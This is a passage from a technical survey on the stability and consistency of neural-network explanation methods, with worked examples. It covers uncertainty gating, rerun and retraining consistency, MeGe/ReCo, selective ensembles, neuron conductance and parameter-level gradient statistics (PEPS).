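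The index has no correction for scale, so dividing all attributions by 100 turns a drift of 1 into 0.01 and an index of 0.50 into 0.99. An image spreads its attributions over thousands of values, most of them tiny, so the index does not show that integrated gradients is far more reliable on images. Sengupta and colleagues warn that drift on images is not comparable with drift on the other data. They also recomputed the index with three different distances, and the ranking of methods hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Rankings within one dataset therefore deserve more trust than the index values.

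Even the rankings are odd. The best method, MCIR, is based on statistical dependence between features and output and has zero drift by construction, so its perfect score was guaranteed. One drift value is negative, which is impossible for a distance. In the time-series test, random attributions drifted less than integrated gradients on all three datasets (0.004 against 0.024 on the EEG data). Drift can't be used alone, because it can score random numbers better than a real explanation and, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge, it gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes.

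### Where explanations are least stable

Averages over a dataset hide large differences between inputs. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether one can predict which explanations will be unstable. They looked at epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data near an input. One way to estimate it is to train several models, or run one model several times with random units switched off, and take the variance of the predictions.

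Across four tabular datasets, five kinds of model and four explanation methods, explanations were less stable when uncertainty was higher. Stability here is the rank correlation between the explanations of a clean input and a perturbed one. It was somewhat lower at medium than at low uncertainty, and much lower at high uncertainty. Stability also tended to be lower at higher uncertainty in tests on photographs of tomato leaves.

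The uncertainty estimate is useful in practice because it takes only 10 to 100 model evaluations, whereas LIME needs 1,000 to 10,000 for a single explanation. A user can check the uncertainty first and then skip the explanation or choose a more thorough method for that input.

It also suggests that some instability comes from the model rather than the explanation method. Where the data barely determine the model's behaviour, it may really differ between neighbouring inputs. But uncertain inputs also change class more easily when perturbed, and Mikriukov and colleagues' definition of stability doesn't exclude pairs of inputs with different predicted classes. Part of the correlation may therefore come from comparing explanations of two different predictions.

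## Do repeated runs and retrained models give the same explanation?

Explanations can change even when the input stays the same. Some methods draw random samples, so a second run returns different attributions. Training is also random, so retraining a network can produce an equally accurate model with different gradients. Rerun consistency covers changes between runs of the same method, and retraining consistency covers changes between retrained models.

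### One model, explained twice

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, explain an input once, repeat the explanation with $m$ other random seeds, and average the distances from the first result:

$$\text{Inconsistency}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert e_0(x) - e_j(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $e_j(x)$ is the explanation computed with seed $j$, and the norm sums the absolute differences over all features. The explanations (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.35) are therefore 0.15 apart. *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest distance from the mean explanation instead.

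Repeated runs of a plain gradient give the same explanation, because the model and the input determine it completely. The same is true of integrated gradients with a fixed baseline and fixed steps, even with so few steps that the result is badly wrong. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of explanation metrics that rerun consistency only needs checking for nondeterministic methods.

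SmoothGrad averages gradients over randomly noised copies of the input, so its explanations vary between runs. If the gradient of a pixel has variance $v$ over the noisy copies, two runs with $n$ copies each will differ at that pixel by about $2\sqrt{v/(\pi n)}$ on average. The inconsistency between runs therefore comes from gradient variance and shrinks with averaging. For a variance of 4, the difference is 0.32 with 50 copies and 0.07 with 1,000.

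Like the drift that Sengupta and colleagues measured, this score is not comparable between images and tabular data. A correlation between two runs avoids the problem. If $S$ is the variance of the true mean gradients across the pixels of one map, and every pixel has the same $v$, the correlation is about

$$\frac{S}{S + v/n}$$

With $S = 0.25$ and $v = 4$, it is 0.76 for 50 copies and 0.98 for 1,000.

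Expected gradients has to average over baselines as well as positions on the path. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally likely, the attribution of $x_1$ has a mean of 0.25, but single draws have a standard deviation of 0.32. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 draws.

Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on tabular data about credit, school performance and reoffending, repeating each explanation five times. For SmoothGrad, they averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of each input. Inconsistency was very low for every method except MAPLE, which builds local linear models. They mainly wanted to know whether some groups of people get worse explanations than others, and they found a significant gap in consistency in only one of 36 comparisons. Ortigossa and colleagues measured an inconsistency of exactly zero for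 integrated gradients and 0.03 for LIME on a small network with four inputs.

These results don't carry over to SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image. Fixing the random seed makes every rerun identical and the score perfect, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the map.

### Which positions in a ranking can be trusted?

Users often care less about the exact attributions than about which feature comes first. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat the attribution of each feature as a distribution over reruns and ask how much the distributions of two features overlap. For densities $p$ and $q$, their distance is

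$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t), q(t))\,dt}{\int \max(p(t), q(t))\,dt}$$

The distance between two distributions is 1 minus a continuous version of the Jaccard index. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is "$k$-stable" if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a threshold distance (normally 0.9) apart.

If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the distance has a closed form:

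$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A distance of 0.9 requires $\Delta = 2.67\sigma$, at which point a single run puts the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time. For two SmoothGrad pixels with means of 0.5 and 0.3 and a gradient variance of 4, this takes about 710 noisy copies.

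Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, a random control and DiCE, which derives attributions from counterfactual examples, but no gradient methods. They took 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and ran each method 50 times on each input. The table shows how often one method's $k$ was at least as large as another's for a random forest. Ties count for both methods, so the two percentages for a pair of methods can add up to more than 100%.

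| Comparison | Churn | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP at least as stable as LIME | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
| LIME at least as stable as SHAP | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| DiCE at least as stable as LIME | 20% | 30% | 32% | 18% |

On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP had enough samples to return nearly the same numbers every time, so its perfect separability there is due as much to the computing budget as to the method.

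A low $k$ can mean that features matter about equally, and so have no reliable order, rather than that the method is noisy. When Conti and colleagues moved the true importances closer together in synthetic tests, $k$ fell, as it should. A method can also identify a set of top features more reliably than it orders them. For LIME on the churn data, the top six features stood apart from the rest for about 60% of inputs, and the top four for only about 30%.

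Conti and colleagues point out that the distance can also be misleading. Two features with the same mean attribution have no true order, but their distributions overlap little if one fluctuates much more than the other. With normal distributions, a twelvefold difference in standard deviation is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold. Comparing the means directly, with their standard errors, would avoid this problem.

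### Equal accuracy, different gradients

Disagreement between the explanations of retrained models is a harder problem, because taking more samples doesn't remove it. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can predict the same label for every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere.

Their construction starts with a classifier that outputs "yes" when its score is positive, and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$. It adds a constant to $g$ to make it positive wherever the classifier outputs "yes", and subtracts a constant to make it negative wherever the classifier outputs "no". The new score has the same sign as the old one and the same gradient as $g$, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. For example, $x$ and $\sin(10x) + 2$ are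 both positive for positive $x$, but the gradient of the first is always 1, while that of the second varies between −10 and 10.

The theorem is about models that agree on labels but not on scores, since two models that gave the same score throughout a region would have equal gradients there. It shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them.

Black and colleagues retrained networks with a different random seed or with one example removed from the training data. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, models of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Two top-five lists that share two features have a Jaccard index of 0.25. Two random top-five lists would share 1.25 features on average if drawn from 20 features, and about 0.4 if drawn from 60.

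### A hundred equivalent language models

Retraining a model once can show that explanations differ, but measuring how they are distributed takes many retrained copies. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate copies, whose accuracies did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and used only texts that all 100 put in the same class. They generated the explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses gradients to pass relevance back through the network and gives each word a score.

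Bogaert and colleagues compare two ways to summarise the 100 explanations of a text. The first is a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the variance of the mean explanation across words, and the noise is the variance of each word's score across models, averaged over words. The second is the correlation of each explanation with the mean explanation.

A text of three words and two models is enough to see the difference:

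| Case | Model A | Model B | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | (5, 7, 9) | (−1, 1, 3) | 0.30 | 1 and 1 |
| First word swapped | (−1, 7, 9) | (5, 1, 3) | 0.30 | 0.94 and −0.5 |

The mean explanation is (2, 4, 6) in both cases, and the signal-to-noise ratio is also the same. However, the models disagree about the order of the words only in the second case. The correlation reflects this disagreement, but it does not show that the first word counts for the class in one model and against it in the other. Bogaert and colleagues recommend the correlation for comparing many settings and box plots for examining individual words. To avoid bias, they compute the mean from 90% of the models and correlate it with the explanations of the other 10%.

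However, explanations correlate more strongly with their mean than with each other. If each explanation is a shared part plus independent noise, the correlation between two models' explanations is the square of their correlation with the mean. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean therefore corresponds to only 0.49 between two models, and the lower number is more relevant to someone who has just one model.

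The explanations varied much less when Bogaert and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only the final classification layers. For one 51-word text, they looked at the seven highest-scoring words in each explanation. Across 100 seeds, only 10 different words appeared in the top seven for the frozen models, while most of the text's words did for the fully trained models. The explanation method was the same in both cases, so the extra disagreement must come from the models.

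### MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, turned retraining consistency into two scores for image classifiers, mean generalizability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo). Both use the same procedure:

1. Split the dataset into five equal parts and train five models, each with a different part left out.
2. Take an image $x$ from part $i$. Model $i$ has never seen it, and the other four have.
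3. Compute the explanation of $x$ for all five models, and the distance between model $i$'s explanation and each of the others. The distance is 1 minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation.
4. If both models classify $x$ correctly, put the distance in the set $\mathcal{S}^{=}$. If only one does, put it in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. If both are wrong, discard it.

Always including a model that has not seen the image matters because two models that have memorised it might agree for that reason alone. MeGe rewards small distances between correct models:

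$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } \mathcal{S}^{=}}$$

ReCo asks whether explanations differ more when the predictions conflict. It looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\ \text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

TPR is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that belong to $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, and TNR is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that belong to $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. Suppose $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ contains 0.5 and 0.7. The mean of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ is 0.3, so MeGe is 0.77. The best threshold $\gamma$ is 0.6, where TPR is 4/5 and TNR is 1, so ReCo is 0.8.

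The printed formula divides by the number of distances on each side of the threshold, so it depends on how often the models agree, and therefore on their accuracy. Fel and colleagues call this quantity balanced accuracy and say that it does not depend on the models' accuracy, but balanced accuracy divides by the size of each set. In the example, balanced accuracy would be 0.75 at a threshold of 0.3.

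The results below are for CIFAR-10. RISE hides random parts of the image and uses no gradients, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network never changes by more than its input does, so its gradient has length at most 1.

| Method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
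| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

On the ordinary network, the three methods that produce coarse maps score much higher on ReCo than the other methods. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo, while SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02. Fel and colleagues prefer RISE on ImageNet and recommend Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE overall.

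The reported MeGe values can't be right. A distance of 1 minus an absolute correlation is never above 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5. SmoothGrad's 0.36 would require a mean distance of 1.78. The distances must have been on a different scale from the one described, so at best only the order of the methods is usable.

Ranking methods by MeGe also needs care. Fel and colleagues warn that multiplying by the input raises MeGe, because both explanations being compared then contain the same image. On Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothes on a black background, integrated gradients and gradient times input both reach 0.90, while the plain gradient gets 0.30. Taking the absolute value of the correlation causes another problem, because two maps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders count as identical.

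### Faulty explanations or different models?

When retrained models get different explanations, the cause may be the explanation method, or the models may really use different features. Black and colleagues lean towards the second view, taking inconsistent attributions as a sign that the models reach their predictions by different processes. Fel and colleagues assume that a reliable explanation should survive a small change in the training data, but they also attribute some of the disagreement to the models and suggest looking for models that are easier to explain.

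Not every explanation method can be required to give the same explanation for retrained models. Suppose a lender's data contain this year's income, $x_1$, and last year's, $x_2$, and the two are equal for every past applicant. Training might produce $f = x_1$ or $f = x_2$, which give the same output for all of those applicants. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is correct for its own model. A method that returned (½, ½) for both models would have perfect retraining consistency but would describe neither of them.

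A difference between two models' gradients matters as soon as someone acts on the explanation, even if no real input had revealed it before. If an applicant's income rises this year, the first model gives a higher score and the second gives the same score as before. One could otherwise argue that a difference no real input reveals is not worth explaining. Many differences between gradients are probably of this kind, because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and training hardly constrains the gradient in the other directions.

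The experiments point to both causes. Fel and colleagues deliberately damaged their models by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell, while a faithfulness score hardly changed. So the explanations apparently described the damaged models as well as the intact ones, and it was the models that had drifted apart. The 1-Lipschitz networks support the same reading, since SmoothGrad's ReCo rises from 0.15 to 0.90 without any change to the method. (They also had a much smaller architecture than the ResNet-18, so the gain may not come from the Lipschitz constraint alone.)

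Yet for the same five ResNets, ReCo ranges from 0.09 to 0.64 depending on the method, so the models cannot explain the spread. Coarse maps may be more consistent, without being more correct, because they leave out the detail in which the models differ. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends MeGe and ReCo both for choosing a method for a given model and for finding models with better explanations. The scores can be used to compare methods only if the models stay fixed, and to compare models only if the method stays fixed. A method with a high score still has to be checked for faithfulness.

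Two further measurements would help to separate the causes. The first, rerun consistency, shows how much of the variance comes from sampling. If a pixel's SmoothGrad attribution has a variance of 0.09 across retrained models, and each value averages 100 noisy copies with a gradient variance of 4, then sampling accounts for 4/100 = 0.04 and differences between the models for the remaining 0.05. The second is a cross-test, which removes model A's top features from the input of both A and B, then repeats the test with B's top features. If A's score drops much more than B's in the first case, and B's drops much more than A's in the second, the models depend on different features. If the scores drop equally, the explanations exaggerate the difference between the models.

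### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues propose to reduce the disagreement by combining models. A selective ensemble takes a majority vote among $n$ models trained with different seeds or slightly different data. It abstains if a statistical test finds that the lead of the most popular class over the runner-up could be due to chance. With ten models, two classes and a significance level of 5%, a 9–1 vote is enough for a prediction ($p = 0.02$), but an 8–2 vote is not ($p = 0.11$).

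At significance level $\alpha$, the probability that the ensemble returns a class other than the one most retrained models would choose is at most $\alpha$. If two such ensembles each abstain on a fraction $\beta$ of inputs, their outputs differ on at most a fraction $2(\alpha + \beta)$ of inputs, counting an abstention as an output. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.03$, this limit is 16%, but the ensembles did much better in practice. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never predicted different classes for the same input, and in most cases they abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs.

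Ordinary ensembling also doubled the average agreement between attributions on the main measures, and abstaining helped further when the individual models varied a lot. Much of the improvement comes from averaging. If the gradients of two single models have a correlation of 0.3, the average gradients of two separate groups of ten models have a correlation of about 0.81, because the parts unique to each model mostly cancel out.

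This requires ten times as much training, and the explanation describes the group of models, so someone who has to explain a decision that a single model has already made can't use it.

### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use "consistency" in yet another sense. They don't compare gradients, runs or models. They require that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction from the model. For an input $x$ with explanation $\pi$, local consistency is

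$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x)\ \big|\ e(x') = \pi\big)$$

where $x'$ is a random input from the data, and global consistency is the average over all inputs. Suppose ten landscape photographs get the explanation "contains a zebra", and a model classifies nine as savannah and one as rainforest. Local consistency is 0.9 for each of the nine and 0.1 for the other one, which gives an average of 0.82. ReCo rests on a similar idea, but it compares two models on one image, while Dasgupta and colleagues compare two inputs to one model.

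Plain gradients score poorly on consistency. A gradient determines a function only up to a constant, so it may not determine the prediction. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so if it puts half the inputs in each of two classes, consistency is 0.5, no better than guessing. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, because its attributions add up to the output minus a constant. The same argument applies to integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, because completeness means their attributions add up to the output minus the baseline's output, which is constant.

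A method can be perfectly consistent without explaining anything, for example by only repeating the predicted class. A method is also perfectly consistent if no two inputs share an explanation, which is usually the case when each explanation contains thousands of decimal numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues show that one cannot verify consistency from samples unless many inputs share an explanation. To measure the consistency of gradient maps, one would first have to group similar maps, and the score would depend on the grouping.

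## How can the three statistics be computed for a model's parameters?

Weights and biases have gradients too, so the same statistics can describe how an output depends on a network's parameters. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne and colleagues sample inputs and parameter values together and compute the mean gradient, variance, stability and consistency for every weight and bias. They call the method Parameter Explanations using the Product Space (PEPS). Earlier methods mostly scored neurons rather than parameters.

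### Scoring a neuron

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that flows through one hidden unit. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$, the unit's activation $y$ changes, and the output $F$ changes with it. The chain rule gives

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

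The conductances of all units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if no skip connection bypasses the layer. A convolutional filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. Its score is the sum of the conductances of the units it produces.

Dhamdhere and colleagues needed several custom operators to compute this, and it was so slow that they limited one test to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over input features collapses into the rate at which $y$ itself changes along the path:

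$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\left(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

This form is called neuron integrated gradients. It takes one ordinary backward pass for each of the $n$ steps. On a small digit classifier, 10 steps worked as well as 100.

For example, suppose a network computes $y = 2x$ and then $F = \min(y, 1)$, with input 1 and baseline 0. At the input, $y$ is 2 and the gradient of $F$ with respect to $y$ is zero, so the plain gradient makes the unit look irrelevant. Five steps along the path take $y$ through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 after that, so the sum is 0.8, and finer steps approach the exact value of 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues, whose example this is, print a maximum instead of a minimum, but it only works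 with the minimum.)

Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time and found, on 100 ImageNet photographs, that a filter's conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the class score. Internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the change in activation, had a correlation of only 0.49. Gradient times activation reached 0.92, but they point out that removing filters one at a time favours it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, instead start with a chosen region of an attribution map and look for the neurons responsible for it.

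### Why a weight needs a different method

Conductance cannot score a weight, because a weight keeps the same value along the whole path. If $y$ in the formula is a weight, $dy/d\alpha$ is zero, and so is the integral.

The unit's score is also a poor guide to its weights. Suppose a unit sums two inputs with weights 5 and −4 in one network, and with weights 0.5 and 0.5 in another. For the input (1, 1), the activation is 1 in both networks. The unit's share of the prediction is also the same in both, given a baseline of (0, 0) and the same linear connection to the output. But setting the first weight to zero changes the activation from 1 to −4 in the first network and from 1 to 0.5 in the second. One has to differentiate with respect to the weights to tell these cases apart, and change the weights to learn how that derivative behaves at other weight values.

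### The PEPS formulas

Let $F_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be their trained values. $S_x$ is a set of inputs, in most of the experiments the training set, and $S_\theta$ is a ball of locality radius $\rho$ around $\theta_0$. The product space contains every pair of an input from $S_x$ and a parameter setting from $S_\theta$. Payne and colleagues average the parameter gradient over these pairs:

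$$\mathbb{E}_{S_x \times S_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\right] = \frac{1}{|S_x||S_\theta|}\int_{S_x}\int_{S_\theta}\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\,d\theta\,dx$$

They carry over the other statistics from inputs without writing them out. Replacing inputs with parameters in the definitions gives

$$\text{Variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x))^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\right]\right)^2$$

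$$\text{Stability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\theta - \theta_0,\ \nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

$$\text{Consistency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x),\ \nabla_\theta F_{\theta_0}(x)\right)\right]$$

where the squares apply entry by entry and every average runs over the pairs. This version of consistency compares two gradients for the same input. One could also use the average gradient over all inputs as the reference, and the paper leaves the choice open. It makes a large difference. If a weight has gradients of 3 and −1 for two inputs, the average is 1, and the second gradient disagrees with it even when no parameter has moved.

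Gradient variance now has two sources, which one can separate:

$$\text{Variance} = \text{Var}_x\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla_\theta F]\right) + \mathbb{E}_x\left(\text{Var}_\theta[\nabla_\theta F]\right)$$

The first term comes from differences between inputs and the second from differences between parameter values. In the linear model $F = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, the parameter gradient is $(x_1, x_2, 1)$ whatever the parameters are, so the second term is zero. The gradient variance of $w_1$ is then the variance of $x_1$ in the dataset, and the gradient variance of the bias is zero. Anyone studying the model rather than the data should report the two terms separately.

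A small network illustrates both terms. Let $F = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, with trained weights of 1 and 1, inputs 1 and 3, and parameter samples in which each weight is either 0.5 or 1.5. The gradient for $w_1$ is $w_2x$, so it takes the values 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5 equally often. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 2.25, of which 1 comes from the inputs and 1.25 from the parameters. The parameter part comes entirely from varying $w_2$. If only $w_1$ varied, the variance would be 1, because the output is linear in $w_1$ while $w_1$ is positive. In any ReLU network, a class score is piecewise linear in each weight, so apart from jumps in the gradient at the kinks, the parameter term measures how weights interact.

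Like internal influence, the mean gradient has the drawback of leaving out the weight's value. A weight of −2 with a gradient of 3 lowers the output by about 6 compared with a weight of zero, but its mean gradient is positive.

### The steps and their cost

The method takes five steps:

1. Draw $n_x$ inputs from the dataset and $n_\theta$ parameter settings from the ball.
2. For each input, compute the gradient at the trained parameters and keep it as the reference for consistency.
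3. For each pair of input and parameter setting, load the parameters and run one forward and one backward pass, which returns the gradient for every weight and bias.
4. Add each gradient, its square and the two cosines to running totals.
5. Divide the totals by $n_xn_\theta$ and subtract the squared mean from the mean square to get the variance.

Payne and colleagues used 32 inputs and 32 parameter settings in their pruning experiments. Combining each input with each setting takes 1,024 passes, plus 32 for the reference gradients. Training their ResNet-18 took about a thousand times as many, since they ran 20 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for a total of a million passes. Standard software returns the average gradient of a batch, but the variance and cosines require a separate gradient for each image.

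The 1,024 gradients provide less information than 1,024 independent ones would, because they involve only 32 images. Suppose the gradient of a weight has a variance of 8, with 4 from the inputs, 1 from the parameters and 3 from their interaction. The variance of the estimated mean is then $4/32 + 1/32 + 3/1024 = 0.16$. With 1,024 pairs that each use a new input and a new setting, it would be $8/1024 = 0.008$, which is 20 times smaller. Drawing new pairs requires no extra computation for the mean, variance and stability, but it nearly doubles the computation for consistency, because every new input needs its own reference gradient.

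### How far do the parameters move?

The paper defines the ball as centred "at a parameter" and allows a parameter to be either a single weight or a group, such as a filter. It does not specify whether all weights move at once. Moving them one at a time would be impractical for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters and would need about 11 billion passes. Payne and colleagues presumably moved many together, but the size of each weight's change still depends on what the ball covers. A uniform draw from a ball in $n$ dimensions changes each entry by typically $\rho/\sqrt{n+2}$:

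| The ball covers | Typical change per weight, $\rho = 1$ | Typical change per weight, $\rho = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 million parameters | 0.0003 | 3 |
| One filter with 4,608 weights | 0.015 | 150 |
| One weight | 0.58 | 5,800 |

Weights in a filter of this size usually start training with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A radius of 1 is therefore a tiny change if the ball covers the whole network, but far larger than the trained values if each weight has its own ball. At a radius of 10,000, which Payne and colleagues used for their histograms, the change is at least 100 times the size of a typical weight in all three cases. The perturbed weights are then essentially random, so their gradients reveal little about the trained values.

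A model's parameters have no reference weights to draw lines towards, unlike the images, which had reference photographs. If the parameter offsets point in random directions, stability does not have the bias that one-sided sampling caused for images.

### What the cosines mean for one weight

The cosine between two single numbers $a$ and $b$ is $ab/(|a||b|)$, which is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. For a single weight, both statistics therefore reduce to

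$$\text{share of agreeing signs} - \text{share of disagreeing signs}$$

Stability compares the sign of the gradient with the direction in which the weight moved, and consistency compares it with the sign of the gradient at the trained value. For images, Payne and colleagues avoided comparing signs by pairing colour channels, but weights have no natural pairing. Their PEPS histograms have one stability value and one consistency value per weight, which suggests that they compare signs for weights, although they do not state this explicitly.

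Consistency does not depend on the size of the gradient. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.001 at its trained value and gradients of 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and −5 at four sampled points. Its consistency is 0.5, because three signs agree and one does not, but its mean gradient is −1.25. Gradients of zero, which have no sign, are common in ReLU networks because a weight has no effect when its unit is inactive. If the software returns 0 as the sign of these gradients, they pull the score towards zero.

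On the other hand, stability works better as a test for an optimum with one weight than it does with a whole image. Suppose the loss for one input is a parabola in the weight, and its lowest point lies at a distance $d$ from the trained value. If only this weight moves, uniformly within a distance $\rho$ in either direction, counting signs gives

$$\text{Stability} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\rho}\right), \qquad \text{Consistency} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{\rho}\right)$$

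For the loss $(w - 1)^2$, a trained value of 1.2 and a radius of 1, the stability is 0.8 and the consistency is 0.2. If the parabola opens downwards, stability changes sign and consistency stays the same. The two scores thus contain nearly the same information. High consistency means that the weight is far from its optimum for that input, relative to the radius, so it does not indicate quality.

Moving all weights together weakens this result because the change in one weight's gradient then depends on millions of other offsets. These act like noise, and enough noise drives both scores towards zero. The scores also have sampling error. With 1,024 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.03 when the true score is zero. If the sign depends mostly on the input, using 32 inputs raises the standard error to 0.18, so small differences between weights are not meaningful.

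### From weights to filters and layers

Payne and colleagues score a filter or layer by averaging the scores of its parameters, and the whole model by averaging the scores of the groups. They warn that positive and negative values can cancel. For example, a filter with mean gradients of 5 and −5 gets a score of 0, lower than a filter whose values are both 0.1. The same can happen with stability and consistency, but not with variance, which is never negative. Averaging absolute values or squares would prevent this cancellation.

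Variance has a different problem because a few weights can dominate it. Payne and colleagues plotted variance by filter because so many single weights had extreme values. Averaging hides these values but doesn't remove their influence. If one weight in a filter of 576 has a variance of 1,000 and the other 575 each have a variance of 0.01, the average is 1.75, almost all of it from the one weight.

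Averaging over groups also gives small groups too much influence. The largest convolutional layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 2,359,296 weights each. If a set of 64 biases counts as its own group, each bias has 36,864 times as much influence on the model's score as a weight in one of those layers.

One could instead treat a filter's weights as a single vector and compute one cosine for it, an option Payne and colleagues mention but do not pursue. This can give a very different result. If the gradient of a three-weight filter is (10, 0.1, 0.1) at the trained values and (9, −0.1, −0.1) at a sampled point, the cosine of the vectors is 0.9996, but the average of the three single-weight cosines is −0.33. The vector version is more sensible here, because the two weights whose gradients change sign hardly affect the output. Weights could also be grouped by something other than a filter, such as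 the components in the parameter decomposition that Goodfire describes. That method searches for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use for any given input.

### The link to Fisher information

All of these scores depend on the choice of $F$. A classifier has many outputs, so one has to choose a single number to differentiate, such as the score of the correct class or the loss. Payne and colleagues don't specify which they used. The choice matters because images for which the network gives the correct class a low probability dominate the variance of the loss gradient, but not that of the score gradient. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is −0.001 when the network gives that class a probability of 0.999, and −0.5 when the probability is 0.5.

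With the loss, gradient variance has a useful interpretation. Let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss, keep the parameters at their trained values, and let only the inputs vary, each with its correct label:

$$\text{Variance}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}\right]\right)^2$$

Training pushes the average loss gradient towards zero, so the second term is close to zero in a well-trained network. The first term is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher information, the matrix of average products of loss gradients. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. Changing weight $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ shifts the predictions by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2$ times the weight's diagonal entry, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler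 divergence between the old and new predicted distributions.

Suppose a model's only parameter is a bias, the model gives every input a probability of 0.8 for "yes", and "yes" is the correct answer for 80% of inputs. The loss gradient is −0.2 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0.8 when it is not. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.16, which equals the Fisher information. If $F$ is the "yes" score instead of the loss, the gradient is always 1 and its variance is 0, even though the bias alone determines the prediction.

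This makes variance a better guide to importance for weights than for pixels, where a strong linear effect has no variance at all. But several conditions have to hold:

- The average loss gradient must be small. If it is half as large as the standard deviation, the variance is only 80% of the Fisher entry.
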